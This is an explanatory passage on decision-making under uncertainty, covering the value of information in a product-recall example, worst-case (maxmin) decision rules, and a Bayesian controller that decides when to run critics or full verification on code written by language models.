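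A less reliable test is worth less. Suppose it flags 80% of defective batches and 10% of sound ones. A flag raises the probability of a defect to 0.59, so the firm recalls the batch. Without a flag, the probability falls to 0.038, just below the break-even point, so the firm sells. The total expected loss is 0.355, with 0.085 from needless recalls and 0.27 from missed defects. The test is worth 0.6625 − 0.355, or about 0.31.

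Information is worth nothing if no result would change the choice. If a second supplier report could move the probability only to 0.12 or 0.18, the firm would warn customers either way, so it should not pay for the report. Likewise, another round of questions to the model is worth nothing if no answer would change the choice.

Handing the decision to a person is worthwhile only if the reviewer has information the program lacks or can better judge the consequences, and if the improvement is worth more than the reviewer's time.

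Poor calibration can send far too many cases to reviewers. Khan and Misri simulated a program that answers only when it is confident enough to keep errors near 10%. With the original probabilities and a single cutoff, it answered 6.9% of items and passed the rest to reviewers. After recalibration, it answered 46.3%. But setting a separate cutoff for each question type, without recalibrating, raised the share to 45.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from treating the types separately.

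### The price of a cautious rule

If the firm can't get more information, it can use a rule that doesn't depend on a single probability. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known one in 1989. The decision maker specifies a set of probabilities, finds each option's lowest expected utility over the set, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. For the range from 0.08 to 0.30:

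| Option | p = 0.08 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.30 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | −0.72 | −1.35 | −2.70 | −2.70 |
| Warn | −0.47 | −0.66 | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| Recall | −0.92 | −0.85 | −0.70 | −0.92 |

The rule recalls the batch. If 0.15 was right after all, this caution raises the expected loss by 0.19, or 28%, compared with warning. If the true probability is 0.08, recalling raises the expected loss by 0.45. If the true probability is 0.30, recalling lowers it by 0.375.

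The result depends on the range the builder picks. With a lower limit of 0.08, the rule selects a recall if the upper limit is above about 0.24 and a customer warning otherwise. With a range from 0 to 1, it selects a recall regardless of the model's answer. A firm that can split the batch could recall 73% and sell the other 27% with a warning. Its expected loss would then be 0.80 at every probability, which is lower than the worst case for any single option.

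Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, replace the hand-picked range with one derived from the checks the forecasts have passed. They consider every relationship between stated and true probabilities consistent with those checks, and find the policy with the highest worst-case average utility. This policy ignores forecasts that have passed no checks. If the forecasts are decision-calibrated, it maximizes expected utility as if they were correct, so a more cautious policy would not improve the worst-case average.

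In tests on two datasets with forecasts from a small neural network, a policy between these extremes beat ordinary maximization when the data shifted in ways that preserved the partial calibration. It did only slightly worse when nothing shifted. The guarantee covers the average over many forecasts, so a firm could still get a bad result on one batch.

### Counting instead of asking

A builder can also estimate probabilities by counting past results instead of asking a language model for them. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of the separate control layer that Papamarkou had proposed with other colleagues. A language model writes a program, and the controller maintains an estimate b of the probability that the program is correct. At each step, the controller can run a lightweight check (called a "critic" in the paper), request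 a new version, run a full verification, or stop.

After a critic reports a pass, Bayes' rule gives

new b = b × P(pass | correct) / [b × P(pass | correct) + (1 − b) × P(pass | incorrect)]

A new version can repair a broken program or break a correct one, so after a rewrite

new b = b × (1 − P(break)) + (1 − b) × P(fix)

If R is the reward for a correct program, the actions have these values:

- Verify: b × R minus the cost of verification.
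- Run a critic: the average value of the best next action after its report, minus its cost.
- Rewrite: the value of the best next action at the new b, minus the cost of writing.
- Stop: zero.

In an invented example, b is 0.2, the reward is 100 and verification subtracts 30 from utility. Verifying at once is worth 20 − 30 = −10. Suppose a critic passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones, and running it subtracts 2. A pass has probability 0.26, raises b to 0.69 and makes verification worth 39.2. After a failure, the controller stops. Running the critic is worth 0.26 × 39.2 − 2 = 8.2, so the controller should run it.

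Papamarkou and colleagues estimated the probabilities from labeled runs. They generated three programs for each task, ran the critics and the full verification on all of them, and used 75% of the tasks for fitting and 25% for testing. If a critic passed k of n correct programs, they estimated P(pass | correct) as (k + 1) / (n + 2), which is never exactly 0 or 1. They used the same method on successive versions of programs to estimate the chances that a revision fixes an incorrect program or breaks a correct one.

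The experiments covered six models that wrote code, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nine benchmarks, from short exercises to repairs in large software projects. The share of first attempts that were correct ranged from 5% to 96%. Papamarkou and colleagues varied the reward and the cost of verification and recorded which policy did best:

| Cost of verification divided by reward | Usual winner |
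|---|---|
| Below about 0.1 | Verify everything |
| About 0.1 to 1 | Verify if the public tests pass |
| Above about 1 | The Bayesian controllers |

The simple test rule did well where public test results predicted hidden ones well, because one pass or failure was enough to decide and the other critics added almost nothing. Verifying everything also did well when most first attempts were correct.

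The controllers' success in the last row is less impressive than it sounds. If verification costs more than the reward, it isn't worth doing even for a program that is certainly correct. The best policy is to stop at once, and none of the eight comparison policies did that. The controllers' largest gains in the main results, 43 to 75 points per task, came on the two benchmarks where verification cost 90 and the reward was 100. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on one of them, about 21% of first attempts were correct, so verifying everything would lose about 69 points per task. The controllers did 67 points better than that, so they scored about zero, the same as a program that did nothing.

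On the other seven benchmarks, where verification required few resources, a simpler rule or a published method for revising code matched or beat both controllers in about two-thirds of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Where a controller won, it won by only 1 to 4 points. The hardest set of exercises had about 26 test tasks, so one more correct program there adds almost 4 points.

How far ahead a controller planned mattered. One controller looked three steps ahead. The other, called greedy, looked only one step ahead and sometimes did up to 19 points worse than verifying everything. The greedy formula assumes that verification follows a critic whatever the critic reports. Because b is the same on average before and after a report, a critic adds only its cost under that assumption. A critic is useful because the controller can stop or rewrite after a failure, and the greedy formula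 leaves out those options.

The counts also don't show whether two critics make the same mistakes. The controller multiplies their evidence as if their errors were independent. In the example above, a pass from a second critic with the same error rates would raise b from 0.69 to 0.95, but b should stay at 0.69 if the second critic merely repeats the first. A builder can check for this by counting how often both critics pass the same incorrect program.

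The probabilities still helped rank programs by how likely they were to be wrong. On two sets of exercises, with another agent in control, they scored 0.866 on a measure where higher is better, while the best score based on the model's own word probabilities was 0.801.

Counting works well for coding because tests can label thousands of programs automatically. With few cases, the numbers added to the counts can decide the choice. If a firm found no defects in 20 batches, adding 1 to the defect count and 2 to the batch count would give an estimated defect rate of 1/22, or about 0.045. That is just above the break-even point of 0.04, so the code would warn customers.
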